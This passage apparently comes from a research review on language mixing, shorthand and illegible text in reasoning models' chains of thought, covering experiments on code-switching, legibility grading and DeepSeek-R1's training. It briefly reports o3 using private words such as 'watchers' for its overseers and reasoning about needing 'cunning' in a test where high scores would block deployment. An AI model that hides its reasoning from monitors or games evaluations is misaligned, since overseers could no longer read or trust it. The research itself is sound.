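The model also uses English for stock phrases that organise an answer. It may write "wait a minute" before checking a step in Chinese, or end a Chinese solution with the heading "Final Answer". Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned these phrases from its fine-tuning examples. Such a switch does not necessarily help the reasoning around it.

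In the fourth pattern, the model gets stuck, writes that it may have made a mistake, and continues entirely in the other language. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be a way to "clear its mind", but found that the model often failed to solve the problem after switching.

The fourth pattern makes a simple comparison of mixed and unmixed traces hard to interpret. If models switch when they are likely to fail, mixed traces will end in wrong answers more often even if switching helps. Li and colleagues found that harder problems led to longer responses, and that longer responses had somewhat more switches per token and a larger share of English. Researchers therefore have to intervene on switching itself to measure its effect.

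### Blocking the switches

Li and colleagues made QwQ-32B-Preview answer Chinese questions entirely in Chinese by setting the probability of English tokens outside formulas to zero. This restriction lowered its accuracy on the Chinese MATH500 problems from 90.6% to 85.0%, a loss of about 28 problems out of 500. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0017, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

The result was the opposite on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, where the model did better when it could write only in Chinese. Li and colleagues think the training data probably contained such questions mostly in Chinese, so the model reasons about them better in Chinese but still tends to switch to English.

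The model's scores on the English versions of the same questions support this explanation. It solved 92.6% of MATH500 in English against 90.6% in Chinese, and 84.3% of the Gaokao questions in English against 87.7% in Chinese. Blocking English lowered its score on MATH500, where it was stronger in English, and raised its score on the Gaokao questions, where it was stronger in Chinese. The model also hardly ever mixed languages on the English version of MATH500, where it got its best score. Access to the stronger language could explain all these results without any special advantage from combining two languages.

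The blocking itself could also have caused some of the drop in accuracy. When a model is about to write "undefined" and can't, it has to continue with a less probable token, and the rest of its output follows from that unusual choice. Li and colleagues mention this limitation. Researchers could measure the effect by blocking equally probable words in the same language and seeing how far accuracy falls. The Gaokao result is some reassurance, because blocking didn't lower accuracy there, but it may still have done harm that was outweighed by the benefit of staying in Chinese.

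All of these interventions used QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages far more than any other model Li and colleagues tested. They chose it partly because they lacked access to other models that mix freely.

### Choosing when to switch

Li and colleagues then tried to keep the helpful switches and remove the harmful ones. At many points in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces, they prevented a switch that the model was about to make, or forced one where both languages were plausible. They let the model finish and compared the final answers with and without the switch. They counted a switch as helpful if the answer was right only with it, harmful if the answer was right only without it, and neutral otherwise.

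Of the 2,670 language switches labelled on the Gaokao questions, 76% made no difference to whether the answer was right, 14% were helpful and 10% were harmful. Some of the helpful and harmful labels are doubtful, because changing one token can send the rest of a long trace in another direction. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language would presumably also turn some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones.

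They used these labels to train a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a switch at that point would help. During new responses, the probe could block a switch or force one. Over five random splits of the data into training and test problems, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions (standard deviation 2.12).

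These gains are small and were measured on small sets; on the Gaokao questions, 2.92 points corresponds to three or four questions out of 118. Nearly two thirds of the probe's interventions on those questions pushed the model towards English, although the model did better on them when restricted to Chinese. If the gain is real, it can't come from simply using the stronger language throughout, and some individual switches must have helped. A probe that Li and colleagues trained on the Gaokao questions also raised accuracy on MATH500 by 3 points, which makes it less likely that the probe had only learned peculiarities of one set.

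By Li and colleagues' own labels, the typical language switch made no difference, a minority of switches helped, and nearly as many did harm. Their conclusion that mixing is a "strategic reasoning behavior" therefore seems too strong.

### Forcing a model to reason in one script

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, ran a similar experiment in six languages. They restricted the models' traces by script, because the tokens of different scripts don't overlap. A script is the set of characters a language uses, such as Latin for English and French or Han for Chinese. The models could write their final answers in any script.

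The task was knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out from their statements who is which. Wang and colleagues translated the puzzles from English into the other five languages. The table gives accuracy averaged over three distilled DeepSeek models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters:

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
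|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |

Restricting the models to Chinese characters on Chinese puzzles lowered their scores by about 1 point, much less than the 5.6-point drop that Li and colleagues found. One likely reason is that these models rarely switch out of Chinese on Chinese questions, so the restriction blocked little. They had learned from R1's outputs, and DeepSeek had trained R1 to keep to one language.

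For Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, the models did best when they reasoned in the Latin script, which in practice probably meant mostly English. On average, allowing Latin and Han together never beat the better of the two alone. This again suggests that the benefit comes from using a strong language rather than from mixing languages. The mixtures the models produced without any restriction were far from the best available, since the models did better on these three languages when limited to Latin.

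In one exception, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of the Arabic puzzles when it could use both Arabic and Han characters, but only 37% with Arabic alone and 45% with Han alone. The same model scored 35% with no restriction and 66% when limited to Arabic, Latin and Han, although its unrestricted traces were already mainly in languages that use those three scripts. Such a small restriction shouldn't nearly double accuracy, so while mixing may have helped, something else probably affected these results.

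Wang and colleagues left out R1-Zero because of the computing resources it needs, and Li and colleagues intervened only on QwQ-32B-Preview. So neither experiment shows how blocking R1-Zero's language switches would affect its answers.

### The case that mixing hurts

The main evidence against mixing also comes from knights-and-knaves puzzles. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 of them, using rewards for the format and the answer. All the puzzles were in English, but Chinese words gradually became more common in the model's responses. Responses containing certain Chinese tokens generally scored lower, and Xie and colleagues conclude that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability".

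That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which is a correlation. Wang and colleagues found that models generally mix languages more as these puzzles get harder, and responses to harder puzzles score lower anyway, so difficulty could explain the correlation. In the same analysis by Xie and colleagues, responses with "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average, while those with "reevaluate" scored lower. The hyphen is unlikely to have improved the reasoning, and the unhyphenated spelling was so rare that its score may have depended on a handful of responses.

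The growth of Chinese during training is also some evidence against the claim, since rewards for correct answers should discourage a habit that makes answers wrong. Chinese could still have spread as a by-product, or because it appeared mostly on hard puzzles, where it did little harm.

In one published trace, however, a switch is followed by a mistake. The model begins a six-person puzzle in English, then changes to Chinese and supposes that Jacob is a knight. It infers that Benjamin is a knave, but two lines later it relies on Benjamin's statement as if it were true. It concludes that three people are knights and three are knaves, when everyone except Jacob is a knight. This logical mistake could have happened in English, but the example doesn't support the idea that this model reasons better in Chinese.

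### Beyond Chinese and English

Several papers from 2026 cover more languages. The broadest, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026), collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. Most non-English questions led to traces dominated by English. Questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to traces dominated by Chinese, although none of these languages is related to Chinese or shares its script. The models commonly switched languages to translate part of the question into one they handle better, or to quote the question in its original words.

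Lin and Jurgens then analysed 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. They used a statistical model intended to separate the effect of switching from differences between models, languages and questions. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when English dominated the trace as when the language of the question did. Among mixed traces, correct answers were associated with accurate word choice across languages and a more even balance between them, while frequent switching was associated with wrong answers.

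An even balance with few switches means long stretches in each language, whereas most of QwQ-32B-Preview's switches are short English phrases. The associations are modest, though, and a language model judged the accuracy of the word choice. In Lin and Jurgens's first collection of traces, the frequency of switching had no significant relation to accuracy.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary translation, with no reasoning examples, and the models then switched languages more accurately and less often. The fine-tuning also raised accuracy on reasoning questions by 1.7 points in the four languages with the least training data. Better switching may explain part of this gain, but a model that has practised translating Swahili will also understand a Swahili question better.

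Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, avoided forcing a model to write text it isn't used to. They used GRPO to train nine models with up to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages. In some runs, a correct answer earned an extra reward if the reasoning was in English, and in others if it was in the language of the question. Both rewards worked. When models trained in a single language with the second reward were given questions in that language, about 95% of their reasoning traces were in it too.

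Reasoning in English was better on average, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was wider for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. On Wang and colleagues' Hindi puzzles, restricting models to the Hindi script lowered their scores much more, from 35% to 5%. The models and tasks differ, but much of that drop probably came from making models write in a way they had never practised. This suggests that blocking experiments overstate what a model would lose if training gave it time to adapt.

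The small gap is limited evidence, for two reasons. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the question's language only where the starting model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its traces, which leaves out the hardest cases. They also compared one language with another, so their experiment doesn't show whether models allowed to mix languages would have done better than either.

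*Think Natively* (2025) reports that language consistency and accuracy can improve together. Its two M-Thinker models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, were trained with a strict reward for keeping the question, reasoning and answer in one language, and a second reward for aligning the reasoning across languages. The second reward may have produced much of the gain in accuracy, so the result doesn't show that rewarding consistency alone would avoid a loss of accuracy. DeepSeek reported a slight loss of accuracy from its own language-consistency reward.

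### Why switching could help

Switching languages can save tokens on individual words. For QwQ-32B-Preview, "undefined" is one token, while each of the two Chinese alternatives takes two. But the model switched only about seven times in a typical response of roughly 2,000 tokens, so saving a token or two per switch would hardly shorten it. If these switches help, greater precision is a more plausible reason than shorter responses.

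There is stronger evidence that models switch languages to use one they reason in better. This would explain why blocking English hurt performance on MATH500 but not on the Gaokao questions, and why Hindi puzzles became easier in the Latin script. It also fits Lin and Jurgens's finding that models often switch languages to translate the question. Bilingual people also sometimes switch to their stronger language for a difficult subject.

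Wang and colleagues looked for the same preference inside the models using the logit lens, a technique that shows which token a model would produce if its calculation stopped partway through. When the 70-billion-parameter model worked on Hindi puzzles, its intermediate layers mostly pointed to Latin-script tokens, and Hindi characters appeared only in the last layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the written traces. Some agreement between the two is unavoidable because the layers produce the trace. Still, the early preference for Latin script suggests that a Hindi trace may hide processing that is closer to English, and that switching to English brings the trace closer to that processing.

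Switching languages might also help a model abandon a failing approach, as 1a3orn suggested filler might. Xie and colleagues speculate that Chinese may be a "hidden fallback" for their model, or that some Chinese tokens put it in a useful internal state. They propose testing whether switching to random tokens would also help. If it did, the meaning of the Chinese would not matter. The best evidence so far on whether switching helps a stuck model is Li and colleagues' observation that such a model often fails even after a full switch, but nobody knows how often it would have recovered without one.

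The remaining explanation concerns training more than any single trace. Wu, Wei and colleagues propose in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) that different languages lead a model to try different solutions, which gives reinforcement learning a wider range of solutions to select from. They first had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solve grade-school problems, either in a specified language or with no language specified. The model often did best with no language specified, and its answers in Chinese scored higher on average than its answers in English.

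They then changed how GRPO forms its groups. For each question, the model wrote five responses, one in a language it chose and four in languages picked at random. The reward depended only on the answer and the format. On four sets of English questions, the resulting model averaged 70.6%, against 66.8% for ordinary GRPO with responses only in English. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved less, from 46.9% to 48.6%.

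This supports the idea that varying the language can help a model learn, but Wu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that the gain comes from language rather than variety in general. Asking for five different solution methods in English might have produced a similar gain. Their method also varies the language between responses and doesn't ask for switches in the middle of a thought, so a model could benefit from it during training even if each trace stayed in one language.

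## Shorthand, drifting words and nonsense: what they are and whether they help

A reasoning trace that mixes Chinese and English still uses each word in its ordinary sense. Models trained with verifiable rewards also write text that is hard to follow in any language, and it is less clear whether this text contributes to their answers.

### What the strange text looks like

The mildest kind is clipped shorthand, which drops articles and verbs as people do in their own notes. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes an OpenAI model deciding how much of a program to write: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." Arun Jose, under the name Jozdien, also commented on 1a3orn's list of possible causes.

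Other traces use ordinary words in new senses. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked several such words through the training of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Early in reinforcement learning, o3 rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". As training went on, it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be checking or scoring its work. It also wrote "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. Across five safety tests, "Redwood" was more common than "OpenAI", and in some it appeared about once every 3,000 tokens. A sentence about "watchers" reads normally, so Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these words.

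In a third kind, a few odd words recur where they make little sense, as in this passage from o3's traces: "But we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage. Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible." In an earlier paper on scheming, Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research compared the words in o3's traces with ordinary web text. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as on the web. In one test, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" came in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". Such exact repetition looks more like a verbal habit than words chosen for their meaning. Schoen and colleagues attribute most of the repetition to o3's later safety training, whereas the shifted word meanings appeared before that training.

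The last kind is word salad, in which unrelated words and fragments replace whole stretches of reasoning. When Jose asked R1 how many products a reaction of bromobenzene could give, the trace began in clear English but later included "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", shortly before the answer, 2. Jose found similar passages in traces from R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ.

Some of the odd words in o3's traces work as a code, and others are noise. In one informal test, a user put "disclaim", "marinade" and similar words into a request for a sudoku puzzle. The model ignored them but commented on random words placed in the same positions. This suggested that these words, which o3 often uses in its traces, are padding, but someone else repeated the test and got a less clear result. In other traces, o3 uses "overshadows" to mean "overrides", in sentences that make sense.

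Schoen gives an example from a test in which o3 would not be deployed if it scored too high. The model writes "overshadow parted illusions", then argues quite coherently that it needs "cunning" to pass. Schoen warns that traces like this fit many incompatible explanations of the model's behavior, and compares drawing a single explanation from them to reading tea leaves.

### Shorthand that saves no tokens

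If models developed shorthand to fit more reasoning into fewer tokens, the shorthand should be shorter than the ordinary wording it replaces. In April 2026, 1a3orn checked this in traces from DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek trained this model with a penalty for long traces, so its training favored compression.

1a3orn gave the model puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Its traces began in nearly complete sentences and became terser, with fewer forms of "to be" and more lists with no space after the comma. The model also shortened the animals' names, but one passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the names written out. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. "Ct" and "Bd" take one each, the same as "Cat" and "Bird".

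These abbreviations do save keystrokes, which helps a person taking notes but not a model. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating human shorthand from its training data. The model's occasional Chinese also suggests that it was imitating human text, because some of it contains typing errors. One trace has 也不知到, which is meaningless, where the context calls for 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The characters 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese by sound can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from text that people had typed.

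This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but weaker evidence about whether it helps. The token count covers only the abbreviated names in one passage, and dropping verbs does save tokens. The length penalty may also have made the model use human shorthand more often, even though it didn't produce a better shorthand. 1a3orn's analysis does count against the idea that V3.2 was beginning to invent an efficient language of its own.

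### Jose's experiment

Jose made the most direct attempt to find out whether illegible text is useful. He tested 14 models on questions from GPQA-Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

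Jose collected at least 198 responses from each model and divided the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per trace. He then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade each chunk for illegibility. Plain prose scored 1, a chunk with some condensed text scored 3, and chunks that scored above 5, such as the passage about Mom, which scored 8, were difficult to follow.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, but all of them returned to clear prose for the final answer. Later chunks of a trace were much less legible than early ones. Harder questions also led to less legible traces, even after Jose adjusted for the traces' greater length.

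Jose thinks reinforcement learning is the likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3 almost never produced illegible text. But DeepSeek-V3 is a chat model that DeepSeek had already tuned on responses people like, and R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no such tuning. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of verifiable rewards from the effect of skipping that tuning.

To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose took QwQ's traces and cut each one off at the first chunk that scored 6 or more. He gave the text before the cut back to QwQ, closed the reasoning section and made the model answer at once. QwQ did much worse than before, which suggests that the legible part didn't contain all the useful reasoning.

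Jose reports the drop as a 53% reduction in accuracy in the paper's abstract, and as a 36% increase in incorrect answers in a post about the paper. The figures are compatible if both are relative changes, because the first is a share of the right answers and the second a share of the wrong ones. If QwQ had answered 40 questions out of 100 correctly with its full traces, a 53% reduction would leave about 19 correct, and wrong answers would rise from 60 to 81, an increase of about 35%. The real numbers would differ somewhat, since Jose's grading also had a category for partially correct answers.

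In the second test, Jose did not alter the traces. He sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and calculated the correlation between legibility and correctness for each question. The average correlation was 0.061, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. The correlations were positive on some questions and negative on others, but with 100 samples per question, chance alone would scatter them by about 0.1 in either direction.

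The two results fit together if QwQ needs to write something in the later part of its trace, but does no better when that part is illegible. Jose considered three explanations:

- Unstable training may have left the models with a tendency to emit meaningless text. Jose thought the drop after cutting counted against the strongest version of this.
- The models may have developed a dense private code. Jose thought this unlikely, because illegible traces should then have been more accurate than legible ones.
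- The text may carry no reasoning itself but still prompt the model to take its next step. Jose favoured this explanation, and expected that training a model to write legibly would cost little accuracy.

### Objections, and a second run of R1

The cut removes everything after the first illegible chunk, including any clear reasoning that follows. A commenter on Jose's post objected that useful work anywhere after the cut would be enough to explain the drop. A model might write a paragraph of nonsense, return to clear reasoning and then solve the problem. The commenter expected little loss if a capable model were used to delete only the nonsensical words.

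Jose repeated the experiment with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks make the cut more precise, so it removes less of the legible text just before the nonsense. The objection still applies, because Jose still removed all the text after the cut. He demanded an immediate answer because when he let QwQ continue from the shortened trace, it often wrote at least as much new reasoning as he had removed.

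Jose also doubted that anyone could delete only the useless words. o3 uses "watchers" to mean human overseers, but the word looks like noise to a reader who hasn't seen that usage. Jose asked a Claude model to explain one illegible passage and got only the reply that it was confused. The doubt is fair for o3, but the cutting experiment used QwQ, whose traces Jose describes as fairly legible about half the time.

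Another objection, which Jose himself had raised on 1a3orn's post, is that an altered trace is unfamiliar to the model. Caleb Biddulph, whose idea Jose developed in his third explanation, pointed to a small model that had learned to decide loan applications in a biased way. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual reasoning. Biddulph thought the reasoning had been useless and that its absence merely confused the model. If he was right, removing reasoning can lower accuracy that much even when the reasoning contained nothing useful.

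Biddulph proposed a test much like the SPAR team's. It would fine-tune the model on a set of traces with the illegible words removed or replaced with dots. The commenter who raised the first objection predicted, with 90% confidence, a loss of no more than 3% for any model in Jose's study. Jose expected a larger loss for traces as illegible as o3's, but a smaller one than cutting had caused. He had meant to run such an experiment but never did.

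*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, disputes these measurements and describes difficulty reproducing illegible text in open models. Its author found that R1 was much more legible than Jose had reported and that different grading models gave inconsistent scores. Some graders seemed to mark down Chinese words that made sense in context. When the author gave QwQ complete traces, it answered correctly more often with the less legible ones, but the difference disappeared once the author adjusted for length.

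nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, found a likely reason for the discrepancy. Jose had used R1 through a company called Targon, which runs the model on its own computers. nostalgebraist, a blogger who had used R1 extensively, suspected that some companies had set it up incorrectly. The new experiment used Jose's code, with 100 questions and three responses to each, but sent the requests to another company, Novita.

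| R1's results | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the traces in Jose's paper scored above 7. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, R1 was wrong 78% of the time through Targon and 48% through Novita. Both companies seem to have stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. nostalgebraist concluded that Targon's copy was faulty. This is convincing, because a fault in Novita's copy is unlikely to have made R1 better at chemistry.

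Jose agreed that the R1 results "were contaminated by bad inference setups" and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thought the QwQ experiments were interesting, and that they probably depended less on the provider, though he wasn't confident of this. He also pointed out that illegible text can help a model more than writing nothing, even if legible text would help it more still. nostalgebraist accepted the distinction and said the new results addressed only the comparison with legible text.

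Much of R1's word salad therefore probably came from a badly configured copy of the model and not from its training. R1-Zero's average in Jose's paper also needs checking, since at 4.59 it was close to R1's discredited 4.30. The configuration problem doesn't affect DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero was hard to read, because DeepSeek ran the model itself.

### Training on traces that make no sense

Other researchers trained models on deliberately corrupted traces and checked whether the models still learned to solve problems. These experiments also avoid the problem of unfamiliar text.

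In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 by 30 grid. Each maze came with its solution and a trace of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. The trace listed every square A* considered, along with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. For other models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that every trace described a search through the wrong maze.

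| Training mazes | Training traces | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, new cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved more mazes than the models trained on correct traces. They also did far better than the model trained with no traces, so writing an irrelevant trace helped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%.

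They then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions. Over 140 training steps, the model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with loops improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on such mazes, while the validity of its traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. People suspect that something similar happened in R1-Zero, but in this setting a program can check each reasoning step.

The result doesn't extend to every task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems after swapping the traces between problems. The models still solved 82% of problems of the lengths they had trained on, but most of those were short. They solved nearly every problem that needed up to four operations but only 20% of those that needed fifteen, compared with 98.8% for a model trained on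 correct traces. On problems longer than any in training, they scored 16% to 17%, hardly better than the 15% from always answering zero.

A small network can probably do a few operations internally, whatever the trace contains. For a longer calculation, it has to store intermediate results, and a trace from another problem has the wrong ones. It is less clear why irrelevant traces work so well for mazes. They may give the network more tokens over which to calculate.

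Puduppully and colleagues also shuffled words within the training traces, which is closer to word salad. With 10% shuffling, no trace passed their checks, but the model still solved 60.1% of the longest problems, about the same as the 58.0% it solved when trained on clean traces. With 30% shuffling, it solved only 27.8%. A model can evidently learn to work around some nonsense, as in the SPAR team's runs, but too much lowers its accuracy.

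*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that removing all the natural-language text from reasoning chains lowered a larger model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. With the remaining lines in arbitrary order, accuracy was still 83%. The model did need the numbers and the explicit answer. But if the chain already contains the answer, the model may only have to find and copy it, so this is a weak test of whether the words had helped to produce that answer.

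*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on altered reasoning traces. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps reduced accuracy far more than changing the content within steps did. After training on one type of altered trace, the model used the language of reflection without reflecting, opening over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" before there was anything to reconsider.

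Models can also learn from traces whose content is wrong. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), fine-tuning on incorrect traces paired with correct answers gave the best final answers on one question-answering task and comparable scores on two others. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces ending in wrong answers can improve a model's reasoning more than human-written traces do. This second result is less surprising than the one with swapped mazes, because many steps in a trace that ends in a wrong answer may still be sound.

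These experiments show that a trace can help a model without making sense to a reader, but not that strange text is better than clear text. The researchers wrote or corrupted the traces themselves and trained models to imitate them, except in the GRPO stage of the maze study. R1-Zero's oddities, by contrast, arose while it trained on its own attempts.

### Whether drift is the default

The dispute about usefulness rests on a disagreement about whether rewards for correct answers usually move a model away from ordinary language when nobody intervenes. If they do, readable traces are a sign that developers have intervened. If they don't, strange traces are a sign of something unusual in the training.

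Schoen expects outcome rewards alone to shift the meanings of words. He compares the result to hurried personal notes, which are technically English but can be unreadable to anyone else, and doesn't claim that models invent a new language from nothing. His main evidence is o3's use of "watchers", along with DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero and Meta's report of gibberish that training reinforced. When other models are legible, he suspects that their developers shaped the traces directly.

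To nostalgebraist, o3 looks like the exception. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, xAI and several other companies write traces much closer to ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3. On this view, whether a model's traces stay readable depends largely on the text it learned from before reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist also complains that Schoen's position is hard to test, because an illegible model counts in its favour while a legible one can always be attributed to unseen intervention. That complaint is reasonable, but nostalgebraist's own view is hard to test too, since nobody outside these companies knows which of the legible models were trained to be legible.

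1a3orn agrees that the earlier training data sets the style, and regards o3's odd vocabulary as a defect that better training would remove with no loss of ability. OpenAI's later models share some of this vocabulary, but 1a3orn suspects they learned it from o3's traces and so shouldn't count as separate cases. 1a3orn at first dismissed the published examples as rare and hand-picked, but later accepted that the odd words are very common, while still regarding the examples as hand-picked. Jose, whose position lies between the two camps, thinks reinforcement learning can produce illegible text that a model makes some use of, but that this text probably works no better than plain language.

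The newest evidence favours Schoen on some tasks. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, start with a proof that outcome rewards set no limit on drift. For a question x with correct answer y, the expected reward is

Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

where z ranges over all possible traces and π is the probability the model gives to each piece of text. The traces appear only in a sum, so their wording can change in any way that leaves the probability of the right answer intact. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because it keeps the model close to a fixed collection of examples. As Sullivan and Koller say, the proof shows that drift can happen and not that it will.

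Another of their theorems seems to show that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach, but their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. It compares the model's output with what people would write, and it grows without bound as the model stops giving answers that people sometimes give. A model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a human mistake would therefore count as having drifted very far. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a human-like but wrong trace leads to a right answer, the trace's meaning must have changed. That may hold for problems people usually get wrong, but the theorem doesn't show that keeping traces readable lowers accuracy in general.

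Their experiments are more informative. They trained three base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on worked solutions. They then showed parts of each trace, without the question, to three other small models, and measured legibility by how often these models could guess the answer the trace led to.

For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning produced less legible traces than fine-tuning did, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. For Qwen, the two methods produced almost equally legible traces. Qwen's base model could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer. Llama and Gemma could solve very few at the start, and their accuracy roughly tripled or more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that traces drift when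 a model learns new abilities, and drift only slightly when training just brings out abilities it already has.

The second group contains only one model, Qwen, so something else about it could explain the result. The drift in Llama and Gemma was also far milder than o3's. But if the hypothesis is right, both camps could be partly right, and drift would appear mainly where a model has to go well beyond what its base model could do. Drift also made it harder for separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma to follow one another's reasoning, so each run seems to have changed its language in its own way.

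A larger version of this experiment could settle much of the dispute. Developers would start from several base models trained on different amounts of worked reasoning, train them for thousands of steps on hard problems with no reward for style, and publish traces from every stage. Schoen's view implies that words would change their meanings in nearly all the runs, while nostalgebraist's and 1a3orn's implies that the traces from some starting points would stay readable throughout. R1-Zero is the closest existing case, but it is one run from one starting point. Finding out whether the strange text is useful would still require Biddulph's test, in which models are retrained on their own traces with the odd words removed.

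## How DeepSeek-R1 and later models were made readable

DeepSeek's motive for making R1's traces readable was "primarily product-driven", in the words of the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, so it applied whether or not R1-Zero's strange text had been useful. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages of training:

| Stage | Training | What shaped the traces |
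|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of examples | Rewriting and translation of R1-Zero's traces |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language |
| 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Filters for mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps | The same rewards, with helpfulness and harmlessness models added for the last 400 steps |

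Stages 1 and 3 both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so none of R1-Zero's parameters went into R1. R1 could learn from R1-Zero only through written examples, which DeepSeek had edited and filtered. Any strategy missing from those examples was lost unless reinforcement learning found it again.

### Rewriting R1-Zero's traces

DeepSeek gathered thousands of reasoning problems and had R1-Zero write several traces for each. DeepSeek kept only the traces with a correct final answer and a readable format, and used simple rules to catch repetition and mixed languages.

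Human annotators then rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek used their versions as examples in prompts for a language model, which rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 tidied up the reasoning. To deal with mixed languages, DeepSeek instructed it to "translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

The rewriting affected the structure of the traces as well as their wording. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that began by working out what the problem required and then reasoned in detail, with reflection and checking. The examples therefore taught R1 an order of steps, which R1-Zero's training had not prescribed.

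Each of these operations could discard something. The filter removed the strangest traces before anyone rewrote them, and any problem R1-Zero had solved only in those traces dropped out of the examples. Translation can lose precision where the model had picked a word from another language because it fitted better, as QwQ-32B-Preview may have done with "undefined". Rewriting carries the greatest risk, because a rewriter who can't follow a passage has to guess what it means or leave it out. If R1-Zero gave an ordinary word a private meaning, a fluent rewrite would probably restore the ordinary meaning without anyone noticing.

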